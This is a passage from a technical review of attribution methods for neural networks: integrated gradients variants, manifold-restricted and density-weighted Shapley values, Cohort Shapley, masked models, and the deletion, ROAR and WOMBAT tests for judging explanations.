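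Zaher and colleagues tested Manifold IG on photographs of 37 pet breeds and 102 kinds of flower. They report that infidelity, a measure of how badly the attributions predict the change in output when the image is altered, fell from 7.65 for IG to 1.86 for Manifold IG on the pets, and from 15.26 to 3.46 on the flowers. Manifold IG's attributions also changed much less than IG's when the image changed slightly.

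In another test, Zaher and colleagues altered images imperceptibly so that IG's attributions would imitate those of an unrelated picture. On a similarity scale where 1 means the attack changed nothing, IG scored between 0.35 and 0.48 across three networks and both data sets. Manifold IG scored between 0.71 and 0.91. But the attack was aimed at IG's path, so a method with any other path had an advantage. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for Manifold IG might succeed.

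The comparison by Kim and colleagues is less favourable. It includes the same two data sets as well as ImageNet. Its main score is the average class probability while restoring pixels from highest to lowest attribution, minus the average while removing them in the same order, so higher is better. Each cell gives the results for ResNet18, VGG16 and InceptionV3.

| Method | Designed for realistic images? | Pets | Flowers | ImageNet |
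|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | no | 0.379 / 0.526 / 0.344 | 0.177 / 0.318 / 0.255 | 0.159 / 0.240 / 0.192 |
| EIG | yes | 0.342 / 0.485 / 0.323 | 0.187 / 0.322 / 0.255 | 0.150 / 0.233 / 0.191 |
| Manifold IG | yes | 0.359 / 0.501 / 0.327 | 0.174 / 0.308 / 0.253 | 0.160 / 0.235 / 0.194 |
| Guided IG | no | 0.363 / 0.471 / 0.359 | 0.189 / 0.259 / 0.261 | 0.251 / 0.281 / 0.303 |
| Blur IG | partly | 0.546 / 0.625 / 0.525 | 0.263 / 0.312 / 0.256 | 0.312 / 0.326 / 0.347 |
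| Spectral IG | no | 0.521 / 0.653 / 0.533 | 0.253 / 0.322 / 0.282 | 0.342 / 0.374 / 0.378 |

Manifold IG did worse than plain IG in seven of the nine cases and better by less than 0.003 in the other two. Blur IG and Spectral IG, which reveal the image from coarse to fine without a generative model, did far better in most cases. Spectral IG scored slightly higher than Blur IG (0.669 compared with 0.648 on average) in a test that checks whether the highest attribution falls on the object in unaltered images. It took only about 16 per cent longer than IG.

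These results are evidence against the idea that keeping the path on a learned manifold improves attributions, though they come from researchers who developed a competing method, and the pixel test itself uses unnatural images. The scores don't measure how realistic a path is. Zaher and colleagues show examples of their decoded images but don't measure their realism either. So we don't know whether Manifold IG's paths were unrealistic, or were realistic and still didn't help.

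There are reasons to suspect the second. A decoder's images only approximate photographs and are often blurry. Zaher and colleagues trained their classifiers on the autoencoder's reconstructions, so the decoded images resembled the training data. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on the data sets' own training images, so the decoded images may have been unlike the training data. The path also ends at a reconstruction of the explicand, so unless the reconstruction is perfect, the attributions add up to the score of a slightly different image.

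The baseline is also a problem, because the autoencoder could not reproduce plain black or white images. Zaher and colleagues added such images to its training data, which lets the path start at a black image but doesn't supply any photographs between black and a dog. In the example they show, the dog's nose appears before the rest of it. A half-formed dog is smoother than a random mixture of pixels, but it is still not a natural photograph. More generally, if the data form separate groups, every continuous path from one group to another has to cross a gap.

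Newer methods try to improve the generator or the path. Denoising Diffusion Path uses a diffusion model to keep the intermediate images realistic, and Manifold-Aligned Guided IG combines a learned manifold with Guided IG's selection rule. Kim and colleagues describe these methods but don't include them in this comparison.

### Why a realistic path is not enough

Suppose that we could find a perfectly realistic path. The attributions would still depend on gradients that point away from the data, as they did for the two thermometers. A curved manifold doesn't change this. Take the product rule again, with the model

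$$f_c=x_3+c\,(x_3-x_1x_2).$$

All values of $c$ give the same predictions on real data. On the realistic curve $(\alpha,\,2\alpha,\,2\alpha^2)$, the attributions are $-c$, $-c$ and $2+2c$, or $-10$, $-10$ and $22$ when $c=10$. The straight line gives the same attributions, so replacing its impossible inputs with possible ones does not help here.

### Do attributions align with the data manifold?

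Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, therefore examined the attributions instead of the path. The tangent space at an image contains all the directions in which one can change the image slightly and stay on the manifold. They project the vector of attributions $A$ onto this space and compute

$$\frac{\lVert\mathrm{proj}\,A\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert},$$

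which is 1 if the attributions lie entirely in the tangent space and 0 if they are perpendicular to it. In the thermometer model, IG's attributions are $(1+c,\,-c)$ and the tangent space is the diagonal. The fraction is 0.71 for $c=0$ and 0.05 for $c=10$.

Bordt and colleagues needed image data with a known tangent space, so they trained autoencoders and used the images they generated. One of their six data sets consisted of 32 × 32 digits on a 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space. There, a random vector's projection onto the tangent space would be about 0.1 times as long as the vector itself. This ratio averaged 0.31 for the raw gradient of an ordinary network and 0.40 for Input × Gradient. A vector's squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of its tangent and perpendicular parts, so even for Input × Gradient the perpendicular part made up about 84 per cent of the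 squared length.

IG, Input × Gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, were all better aligned than the raw gradient on all six data sets. IG's path is unlikely to be the main reason for its better alignment, because Input × Gradient uses only the gradient at the explicand and was still the best aligned method on the digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Multiplying by the image probably explains much of IG's improvement over the raw gradient.

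People usually preferred the better aligned maps. On CIFAR-10, participants judged that Input × Gradient highlighted the object better than the raw gradient in 217 of 300 comparisons, and chose the gradient in 36. When they compared two attributions for the same digit, they called the better aligned one more structured 315 times and the other 143 times.

These judgements are about how the maps look. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector in the tangent space also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with the model. They therefore propose alignment with the tangent space as a necessary but not sufficient condition for an explanation.

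The condition is disputable even as a necessary one. It implies that the part of an attribution perpendicular to the data explains nothing, even if that part matters greatly to the model. Projecting the thermometer attributions onto the diagonal gives (1/2, 1/2) for every $c$, which removes the arbitrary part. But it also gives half the credit to a thermometer that the model ignores when $c=0$, so the objections to conditional-expectation Shapley apply here too.

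More accurate predictions don't necessarily mean better-aligned gradients. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can label every test case correctly while nearly half of its gradients lie in the tangent space and nearly half are perpendicular to it. In their experiments on the digits, alignment rose early in training and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

Changing the training worked better than changing the attribution method. Adversarial training, which fits a network to images altered to mislead it, raised the gradient's average fraction on the digits from 0.31 to 0.68. Zaher and colleagues cite a later argument by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) that gradients look meaningful to people when a model is more robust to changes off the manifold than to changes along it. In the thermometer model, complete robustness off the manifold means $c=-\tfrac12$. The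 model is then the average of the two readings, and IG gives each thermometer 1/2 because the model uses both.

This removes the arbitrary gradients from the network itself, but only if the network is trained this way, so it doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a network already in use. Zaher and colleagues also note that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and often reduces accuracy.

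## Can Shapley methods avoid unfamiliar mixed inputs in other ways?

Conditional-expectation Shapley avoids impossible mixtures by drawing replacement values that fit the known features, but the distribution of those values is hard to estimate. Other methods discard implausible mixtures or give them less weight, average over rows already in the data, or train the model on incomplete inputs so that such inputs become familiar.

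### Discarding implausible mixtures

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* proposes a method called ManifoldShap. It builds the same mixtures as marginal Shapley but keeps only those inside a region $\mathcal Z$ that is supposed to contain the realistic inputs:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{X'}\bigl[f(x_S;\,X'_{N\setminus S})\;\big|\;(x_S;\,X'_{N\setminus S})\in\mathcal Z\bigr].$$

Suppose only a patient's systolic pressure of 95 is known. A baseline patient with a diastolic pressure of 80 then counts towards the average, and one with a diastolic pressure of 100 doesn't. (The paper's general definition also allows for causal effects between features. The formula above covers the case without them.)

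Researchers can estimate the region in several ways. One is to estimate the density of the data, for instance with a variational autoencoder, and keep the inputs whose density is above a threshold. Another is to take the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the data, such as 99.9 per cent. A third is to train a classifier to tell real rows from copies with some features altered at random, and use its score to weight each mixture.

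The thermometer example shows what the threshold does. The two readings are always equal, so a region without any margin would be the diagonal itself, and a mixture would almost never fall on it. Suppose instead that $\mathcal Z$ is a band that contains every point where the readings differ by less than $w$. For the model $f_c=x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2)$ and the explicand (1, 1), the attributions are

$$\phi_1=\tfrac14+\tfrac w4+\tfrac{cw}2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac14-\tfrac w4-\tfrac{cw}2.$$

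| Band width $w$ | Mixtures kept when one reading is known | $c=0$ | $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | (0.5, 0) | (5.5, −5) |
| 0.5 | 50% | (0.375, 0.125) | (2.875, −2.375) |
| 0.1 | 10% | (0.275, 0.225) | (0.775, −0.275) |
| 0.01 | 1% | (0.2525, 0.2475) | (0.3025, 0.1975) |

The widest band gives marginal Shapley. As the band narrows, the attributions approach those of conditional-expectation Shapley, (0.25, 0.25), and depend less on $c$. But narrowing the band also gives the ignored thermometer more credit when $c=0$ and makes the method discard more of its samples. We can't determine the right width from the data.

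ManifoldShap is efficient in that its attributions sum to the model's output minus its average output inside the region. Models that agree everywhere inside the region get the same attributions, but models that agree only on the data may not, as the $c=10$ column shows. The paper also proves that no distribution confined to the region is closer to the one marginal Shapley uses than ManifoldShap's is.

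The paper guarantees the dummy property only for box-shaped regions, which set a separate range for each feature. This guarantee does little to avoid unfamiliar mixtures, because a box that contains two points also contains every mixture of them. A box can exclude a systolic pressure of 400 but not the combination of 95 and 100. To exclude unlikely combinations, the region has to depend on several features at once. A feature the model doesn't use can then get credit because it affects which mixtures stay in the average.

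The definition also requires the explicand to lie inside the region. An outlier may lie outside it, and people often want outliers explained.

The paper tested ManifoldShap on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model whose output equals the first feature. An altered model added five times the second feature to that output, but only outside a region containing 99.9 per cent of the data. For the original model, ManifoldShap gave the unused second feature the larger attribution in 4 per cent of 500 cases, and conditional-expectation Shapley did so in more than 30 per cent. For the altered model, the second feature received the larger attribution in about 10 per cent of cases with ManifoldShap and more than 50 per cent with the interventional version, which is not restricted to a region.

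The rise in ManifoldShap's figure from 4 to 10 per cent means that some of the altered outputs still affected it. The figure would not have changed if ManifoldShap had excluded every input on which the two models differ. The test also used the original model's interventional values as the truth, so it again scored conditional-expectation Shapley against a quantity that method isn't designed to estimate.

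Another experiment used data that the news organization ProPublica collected on 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to study COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The researchers built their own classifier, which used only race inside the estimated region and only two made-up columns outside it. Marginal Shapley ranked a made-up column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of the 500 people tested and never ranked a made-up column first. Results on crime data for US communities were similar.

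However, the same region determined where the classifier changed its behaviour and which inputs the explanation ignored. An auditor wouldn't normally know which region a dishonest developer had used, and would have to choose their own. Any bad behaviour within the auditor's region would still affect the attributions.

### Weighting mixtures by their density

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* avoids a sharp boundary. Its method, joint baseline Shapley, uses a single baseline and multiplies the model's output by the density of the data at the mixed input:

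$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S})\;p(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S}).$$

A mixture with zero density contributes nothing, whatever the model outputs there. More generally, suppose the model's output changes, but the size of the change times the density is at most 0.01 at every input. Then no $v(S)$ changes by more than 0.01. Conditional-expectation Shapley has no such guarantee, because it divides by the probability of the known values. When those values are rare, an equally rare input can have a large weight in the average.

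The density comes from a classifier trained on equal numbers of real and made-up inputs. If the classifier gives a mixture a 20 per cent chance of being real, the mixture's estimated density is $0.2/0.8$, or a quarter, of its density among the made-up inputs. The researchers limited the classifier's output to between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability, so even an impossible mixture keeps a small weight.

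Multiplying by the density changes what the attributions explain. They now add up to $f(x)p(x)-f(x')p(x')$ instead of $f(x)-f(x')$. In the table of 20 people, the predicted risk is 25 for an active smoker and 10 for an active non-smoker. Smoking is the only feature that differs between them, so baseline Shapley gives it 15. But active smokers are 10 per cent of the data and active non-smokers are 40 per cent, so joint baseline Shapley gives smoking

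$$25\times0.1-10\times0.4=-1.5.$$

The attribution is negative although smoking raises the predicted risk, because active smokers are less common than active non-smokers.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives a more extreme example with two independent, normally distributed features and the model $f=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model exactly. The version that averages over baselines therefore assigns zero to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses.

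Joint baseline Shapley gives two models the same attributions if they agree wherever data can occur. However, it doesn't satisfy efficiency for the model's own output, and a feature the model ignores gets zero attribution only if the density doesn't depend on that feature either. *Threading the Needle* proves that the method's value function is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms. One axiom requires $v(S)$ to be linear in the density, which rules out conditional expectations because they involve division. The theorem is therefore a reason to use the method only if you want this linearity.

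In the paper's test on census data, the researchers trained a network that associated sex with income, then fine-tuned it to reverse this association away from the data while leaving more than 99 per cent of its test predictions unchanged. The attribution to sex became negative under baseline and marginal Shapley. It fell only slightly under joint baseline Shapley, but by more than half under two versions of conditional-expectation Shapley. For one of these versions, however, the researchers had fine-tuned the surrogate network that estimates the conditional expectation, so the result shows what someone who controls the surrogate can do, not how sensitive the method is to the explained model.

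They also tested a ResNet-18 network on photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. They deleted the pixels with the highest attributions and averaged the output as it fell, where a lower average is better.

| Method | Model output $f$ | Output times density $f\cdot p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 0.504 | 0.270 |
| Joint baseline Shapley | 0.549 | 0.207 |
| Conditional-expectation Shapley (surrogate) | 0.556 | 0.348 |

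Joint baseline Shapley was best at finding pixels that affect $f\cdot p$, the quantity it explains, but plain baseline Shapley was better at finding pixels that affect the model's output. In a different test that correlated attributions with output changes for random sets of pixels, joint baseline Shapley scored 0.18, compared with 0.13 for baseline Shapley and 0.12 for the conditional version. Its clearest advantage was training time, since the density classifier took 74 seconds to train and the surrogate took about 50 minutes.

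### Averaging over similar rows

Mase and colleagues object to estimating where realistic data end, since it means explaining one black box with another. Their method, Cohort Shapley, uses no mixtures at all. For each feature, the user decides which values count as similar to the explicand's. For a yes/no feature, similar usually means equal. For a number, it can mean within a fixed distance or in the same range, such as ages 25 to 45. The cohort $C(S)$ contains every row that is similar to the explicand on all the features in $S$, and

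$$v(S)=\frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{j\in C(S)}f(x^{(j)}),$$

where $x^{(j)}$ is row $j$ of the data. The empty coalition's cohort is the whole data set. Each added feature either leaves the cohort unchanged or makes it smaller, and a feature gets credit when this changes the cohort's average prediction.

If every feature is divided into ranges, the method is the same as row matching on the ranges, so their widths matter here too. Mase and colleagues recommend a modest number of ranges and cite research on related statistical problems, where using more than five to ten groups brought little improvement.

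Their example has three yes/no features and the model $f=x_1-2x_2$, which ignores $x_3$. The explicand is (0, 0, 0). If all eight combinations are equally common, the attributions are −0.5, 1 and 0. If (1, 1, 0) never occurs and the other seven are equally common, the attributions are about −0.55, 0.95 and 0.03.

The unused feature $x_3$ gets credit because of the missing row. The average prediction over all seven rows is −3/7. Three of these rows have $x_3=0$, and their average is $(0-2+1)/3=-1/3$. Learning that $x_3=0$ therefore raises the average by 2/21. Once either of the other features is known, adding $x_3$ doesn't change the average. Since $x_3$ comes first in a third of all orders, its attribution is $\tfrac13\times\tfrac2{21}=\tfrac2{63}$.

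An advantage of Cohort Shapley on the same data is that it does not use the model's output at the impossible combination. The model $f=x_1x_2(1-x_3)$ outputs 1 at that combination and 0 everywhere else. It therefore always outputs 0 on real data, and Cohort Shapley gives all three features zero. Baseline Shapley with the baseline (1, 1, 1) runs the model on the impossible input and gives the features −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3.

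Two models that agree on every row of the data get the same attributions from Cohort Shapley. The dummy property fails, as it does for conditional-expectation Shapley. Efficiency holds only relative to the final cohort's average prediction, which can differ from the explicand's own. If the explicand's prediction is 6 and the only other person in its final cohort has a prediction of 10, the attributions add up to 8 minus the overall average, and they can't explain why the two people got different predictions.

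Cohort Shapley needs only a table of predictions, so it can be used when the model itself is secret. Mase and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, whose developers don't publish the algorithm. They used five features of 5,278 Black and White defendants: race (which was not one of the algorithm's inputs), gender, age in three ranges, number of prior arrests in five ranges, and whether the charge was a felony. These features have 120 possible combinations, with an average of 44 people for each, so most cohorts were large enough.

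They explained the prediction errors. Each error is the actual outcome (1 for a new arrest within two years, otherwise 0) minus a 0/1 prediction based on the COMPAS rating. The average attribution to race was 0.054 for White defendants and −0.036 for Black defendants, so White defendants were arrested again more often than predicted, and Black defendants less often. Gender had a larger effect for women, at −0.082.

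Averaging the errors within each racial group is much simpler and gives almost the same group-level result. The average was 0.054 for White defendants and −0.035 for Black defendants. Cohort Shapley adds an attribution for each individual, but we can't tell from this whether the algorithm used race or a stand-in for race. Mase and colleagues also warn that these data are probably inadequate for judging COMPAS itself.

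They consider it essential here to credit unused features. But in the ManifoldShap experiment on the same defendants, the made-up columns were correlated with race, and the researchers counted any credit to them as an error.

### Training the model on masked inputs

All the methods so far take the model as given. A developer can instead train it on inputs with missing parts. The value function is then that of baseline Shapley with a mask in place of each absent feature:

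$$v(S)=f(x_S;\,\text{mask}_{N\setminus S}).$$

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) presents the clearest recent example, a language model called Steerling-8B. It is a masked diffusion model. The standard method for training such a model draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 for each text, replaces each token with a mask with probability $t$, and trains the model to predict the hidden tokens.

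This turns out to suit Shapley values very well. In a text of $n$ tokens, the probability of masking exactly $k$ of them is

$$\int_0^1\binom nk t^k(1-t)^{n-k}\,dt=\frac1{n+1},$$

so every number of masks from 0 to $n$ is equally likely. Stopping a random order of the tokens at a random point gives the same distribution. The training therefore shows the model masked texts in the same proportions as a Shapley calculation would need them. Steerling divides a text into blocks and draws a separate $t$ for each, so this holds within a block but not for the text as a whole.

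Masking also changes the conflict between the dummy property, efficiency and equal treatment of models that agree on the data. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the room's temperature from whichever thermometer readings are visible. A perfect model outputs the visible reading, or 1/2 if both are masked. For the explicand (1, 1), each thermometer gets 1/4, as with conditional expectations. But neither is a dummy feature now, because the model uses each one when the other is missing.

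If the masked inputs count as part of the data, all three requirements can hold at once. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the proof of the conflict are then no longer acceptable, because both would do badly on masked inputs.

Masking avoids unfamiliar inputs only if the model was trained with masks, so it doesn't work for an ordinary model already in use. A well-trained masked model also infers what is missing from what is visible, so its attributions reflect the information in each token, much like those of conditional-expectation Shapley. If a name appears twice in a prompt, masking one occurrence may hardly change the output, and the two occurrences will tend to share the credit.

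### Was the path from mask to word part of the training?

Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients rather than Shapley values for input attribution, with the mask's embedding as the baseline. They state that the path runs through states the model was trained on, but the paper's own account of the training contradicts this.

The training replaces whole tokens. Each position holds either a real token's embedding or the mask's embedding, never anything in between. The interpolated embeddings are

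$$T_{\text{mask}}+\frac sm\,(T_{\text{word}}-T_{\text{mask}}),\qquad s=1,\dots,m,$$

where $T$ stands for an embedding and $m$ is the number of steps. At $s/m=0.3$, the model receives a vector that is 70 per cent mask and 30 per cent word. With 50 steps, 49 of the points are blends of this kind and only the last is real text. The ends of the path are familiar to the model, but the points between them are not.

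For Steerling and other models trained to fill in masks, baseline Shapley's mixed inputs are therefore closer to the training data than the interpolated inputs of integrated gradients are.

The mask is still a better baseline than the zero vectors and padding tokens that researchers use for other language models, since the model has learned to treat it as missing information. Madsen and colleagues also define a simpler attribution, the change in the output score when the mask replaces only one token. This takes one extra run of the model per token. Unlike the interpolated embeddings, these masked inputs meet the paper's requirement that an explanation use only inputs that the model was trained on or explicitly regularized for. But when two tokens are redundant, this method can give both of them almost no attribution.

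The scores from integrated gradients aren't necessarily wrong, because the model may behave sensibly on inputs between a mask and a word even though nobody trained it to. The paper's four interpretability metrics don't test this, since they all concern the concepts represented inside the model. Integrated gradients also needs far fewer runs of the model than baseline Shapley, which is a practical reason to prefer it.

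### Replacement words that carry no information

A mask is supposed to say nothing about the answer. An ordinary replacement word may say a great deal, and this can distort an attribution even when every input is a normal sentence. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, gives the example of a film review, "plot is fun but confusing", which a fine-tuned BERT classifier labels negative. Suppose the coalition contains "is fun but", and "plot" is about to join it. The program has to fill in the missing words before and after "plot" joins:

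| Replacement for "confusing" | Before "plot" joins | After "plot" joins |
|---|---|---|
| "brief" | "practice is fun but brief": 0.51 | "plot is fun but brief": 0.03 |
| "vague" | "script is fun but vague": 0.82 | "plot is fun but vague": 0.71 |

The numbers are predicted probabilities of a negative review. In both rows, adding "plot" lowers the probability, so the word appears to count against the label. But in the ranking Lu considers correct, "plot" is the second most important word in favour of that label. Lu attributes the discrepancy to "practice" and "script", which push the classifier towards "negative" more strongly than "plot" does.

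But these comparisons are also correct in a limited sense, because this classifier does rate the sentences with "plot" as less negative, and a Shapley value measures a word against whatever replaces it. The "correct" ranking is also debatable, since it is the one that did best in a quantitative test of rankings suggested by language researchers.

Lu proposes choosing replacements that tell us nothing about the label $y$, which means that

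$$p(y\mid x_i')=p(y)$$

for the replacement $x_i'$. Since $p(y)$ is hard to estimate, the practical version weights the sampled replacements according to the model's uncertainty. Lu reports that this made explanations more faithful on several language tasks.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a replacement to be neutral, as Lu acknowledges. For example, "not" might be equally common in good and bad reviews, but it changes the meaning of "fun" in "not fun". Even a neutral word can produce an odd sentence, so this method doesn't ensure familiar inputs. It makes the comparison fairer, but two models that agree on all real reviews can still get different attributions.

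## How can one test whether an explanation has been misled?

The correct attributions for a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers test an explanation indirectly, by checking whether removing the features it marks as important changes the output. But removing a feature means replacing it with something, and the resulting input may be unrealistic. These tests can therefore be misled in the same way as the explanations themselves.

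### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test replaces the explicand's features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the output after each step. The score is better if the output falls faster. An insertion test starts from a baseline, such as a blurred image, and restores the features in the same order. Its score is better if the output rises faster. In both tests, every input between the first and the last is a mixed input. Sarpong and Commey point out that both curves depend on the replacement values.

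Take the model $f=2x_1+3x_2$ and the explicand (3, 1), whose output is 9. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions are 6 and 3. If the baseline is the average record, (2, 0), they are 2 and 3, which reverses the ranking. A deletion test gives these outputs:

| Replacement values | Deleting $x_1$ first | Deleting $x_2$ first |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 9, 3, 0 | 9, 6, 0 |
| Averages | 9, 7, 4 | 9, 6, 4 |

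Each baseline, zero or average, does best on the test that uses the same replacement values. This always happens in a linear model, for the same reason as in the loan experiment. It isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear model, but a method that shares the test's replacement values still has an advantage.

A test can also confirm an explanation because both rely on the same impossible inputs. Suppose the two thermometers both read 1 and the model is $f=x_1+10(x_1-x_2)$. IG and baseline Shapley give the attributions (11, −10). Deleting the first reading by setting it to 0 changes the output from 1 to −10, while deleting the second changes it to 11, so the test results match the attribution ranking. The attributions describe the model at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but no pair of working thermometers produces those inputs.

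Infidelity, a score that compares predicted with actual changes in the output, shows why a better choice of test inputs doesn't solve this. For an attribution vector $\phi$ and a random change $I$ to the input, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

If the test lowers both thermometers together, every input is realistic, and the attributions (11, −10) and (½, ½) both predict the change perfectly and score 0. If the test lowers one thermometer at a time, (11, −10) still scores 0, but (½, ½) scores 110.25. The realistic test therefore can't distinguish the two explanations, and the one-at-a-time test distinguishes them by the model's arbitrary behaviour.

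Different tests also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular scores correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that ranked highest on one score often ranked last on another.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make the altered inputs familiar. (Sara Hooker, the first author, is not the Hooker who studied permutation importance.) Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

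1. Train a network and compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the pixels with the highest attributions, say the top 30 per cent, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means that the attributions found more of the useful pixels.

They did this for 18 attribution methods on three image data sets, at five levels of removal, and trained five networks each time. For comparison, they also removed pixels at random.

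Results from random pixel removal alone strongly support retraining. With 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the original ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a retrained network reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than from lost information.

The main result was that removing the pixels IG ranked highest reduced the retrained networks' accuracy less than random removal did, on all three data sets and at every level of removal. The raw gradient did no better. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of the image, did far better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found IG weak on small colour photographs, where accuracy did not drop until 70 per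 cent of the pixels were gone.

One objection to ROAR is that it measures a retrained network, not the one the attributions explain. If the model is $f=x_1$ and the first thermometer is removed, a retrained model will use the second one instead. ROAR then gives the same score to an explanation that names the right thermometer and one that names the wrong one. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this distinction, describing ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the data set.

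Hooker, Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too, and that testing several levels of removal can reveal redundant features through a sudden drop. But their own demonstration on artificial data shows how far the two questions can diverge. It used 16 features:

$$x=\frac{a z}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10},\qquad y=(z>0).$$

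Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal $z$, while all 16 contain the shared noise $\eta$. When features were removed in the order of a ranking that put the other twelve first, a fitted linear model failed quickly without retraining, but retrained models lost no performance until all twelve were gone. The researchers took this as proof that only ROAR had detected a bad ranking.

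The formula suggests that the twelve features show how large the shared noise is, and that a least-squares model uses them to subtract this noise from the four features that contain the signal. Deleting the twelve therefore damages this model. A retrained model can do without them because the remaining four mix signal and noise in different proportions. ROAR correctly located the information on $y$, but the test without retraining also correctly detected that the fitted model depended on the twelve features.

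### Blurring an explanation improves its score

ROAR has another weakness, unrelated to the change of model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the network. Yet in the 2026 version of their paper, a Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image data sets, and another smoothing filter improved it in 74. Some of the differences were small.

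The shape of the removed area seems to explain this. On photographs of 200 bird species, the researchers removed half of each image without using any information from the network. Accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when they removed scattered pixels and 28 per cent when they removed one random rectangle. A network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't do the same for a whole missing part, such as the bird's head.

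This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues noticed that these two methods appeared to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Some of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of the area they remove.

ROAD is a variant of ROAR intended to reduce such distortions, but the Gaussian blur also improved scores in 78 of 81 ROAD comparisons. Song and colleagues still consider both tests useful, but recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are alongside its score.

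### Removal with a familiar mask

A developer can avoid changing the model by training it with masks from the start, as Hase, Xie and Bansal proposed in 2021. The network then learns to treat a mask as missing information, and the deletion test examines the same network that the attributions explain. This follows the principle Hooker, Erhan and colleagues state for ROAR, that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

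A deletion test isn't neutral even when the model was trained with the mask it uses. Baseline Shapley with the same mask still has an advantage because it removes features the same way the test does. The combinations of masked features can also be unlike those in training. Training usually masks features at random, but a deletion test masks the features that one explanation ranks highest, such as all the informative words in a sentence.

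### Networks with a known mechanism

Another approach is to explain a network whose workings the researchers already know. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph neural networks by hand so that each detects one motif, or group of atoms, in a molecule. A graph neural network represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and each atom repeatedly receives messages from its neighbours.

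One network detects a carbon with exactly one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a single bond to some other atom. One unit responds to the double bond and another to the single bond. The network classifies the motif as present if both units are active at the same carbon. Every message is a product of three terms, one each for the sending atom, the receiving atom and the bond, so the message is zero if either atom or the bond is wrong.

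The researchers tested each network on molecules with the motif and on more than five million real molecules without it, and found no errors. They also built two versions of the final step, one that takes the maximum over all atoms and one that uses a formula for "or" that caps the output at 1.

The correct explanation consists of the atoms in the motif. The table gives each method's average score. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen motif atom gets a higher attribution than a randomly chosen atom outside the motif, so random attributions would score 0.5 on average.

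| Method | Maximum | Capped "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Raw gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The last three methods search for important parts of a graph or train a second network to find them. The two purely local gradient methods fail in the last column because the capped output is flat at the explicand. IG looks almost perfect there, and it ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. Shapley value sampling makes some of its errors because it draws too few samples, and its score improved when it drew more.

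Matuszek and colleagues could trace IG's rare errors through the network's weights. For one motif, IG ranked the atoms imperfectly in about 15 per cent of molecules. The motif contains a nitrogen, and the network has separate circuits for nitrogens with three and with four neighbouring carbons. In one molecule, the nitrogen has a fourth neighbouring carbon that isn't part of the motif. The network detects the motif with or without that carbon, but not when the carbon is partly present.

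IG's path makes atoms partly present. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the all-zero baseline, all three terms of a message shrink to $\alpha$, so the unit that recognizes four carbons has the value

$$\max(0,\;4\alpha^3-3).$$

It is zero until $\alpha\approx0.91$. After that, making the extra carbon slightly stronger raises this unit's value and, near the end of the path, the output. IG adds up these gradients, so it gives the irrelevant carbon more credit than two atoms of the motif. Unlike in most image experiments, there is no doubt that impossible interpolated inputs caused the error.

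To make the problem worse, the researchers then rebuilt the carbon–oxygen network with six layers instead of one, adding redundant messages that pass through neighbouring atoms. Both versions give the same predictions on real molecules, but IG explained all 9,999 test molecules perfectly for the original and only 7.6 per cent of them for the new version. IG depends only on the function a network computes, so the two functions must differ on inputs that are not real molecules.

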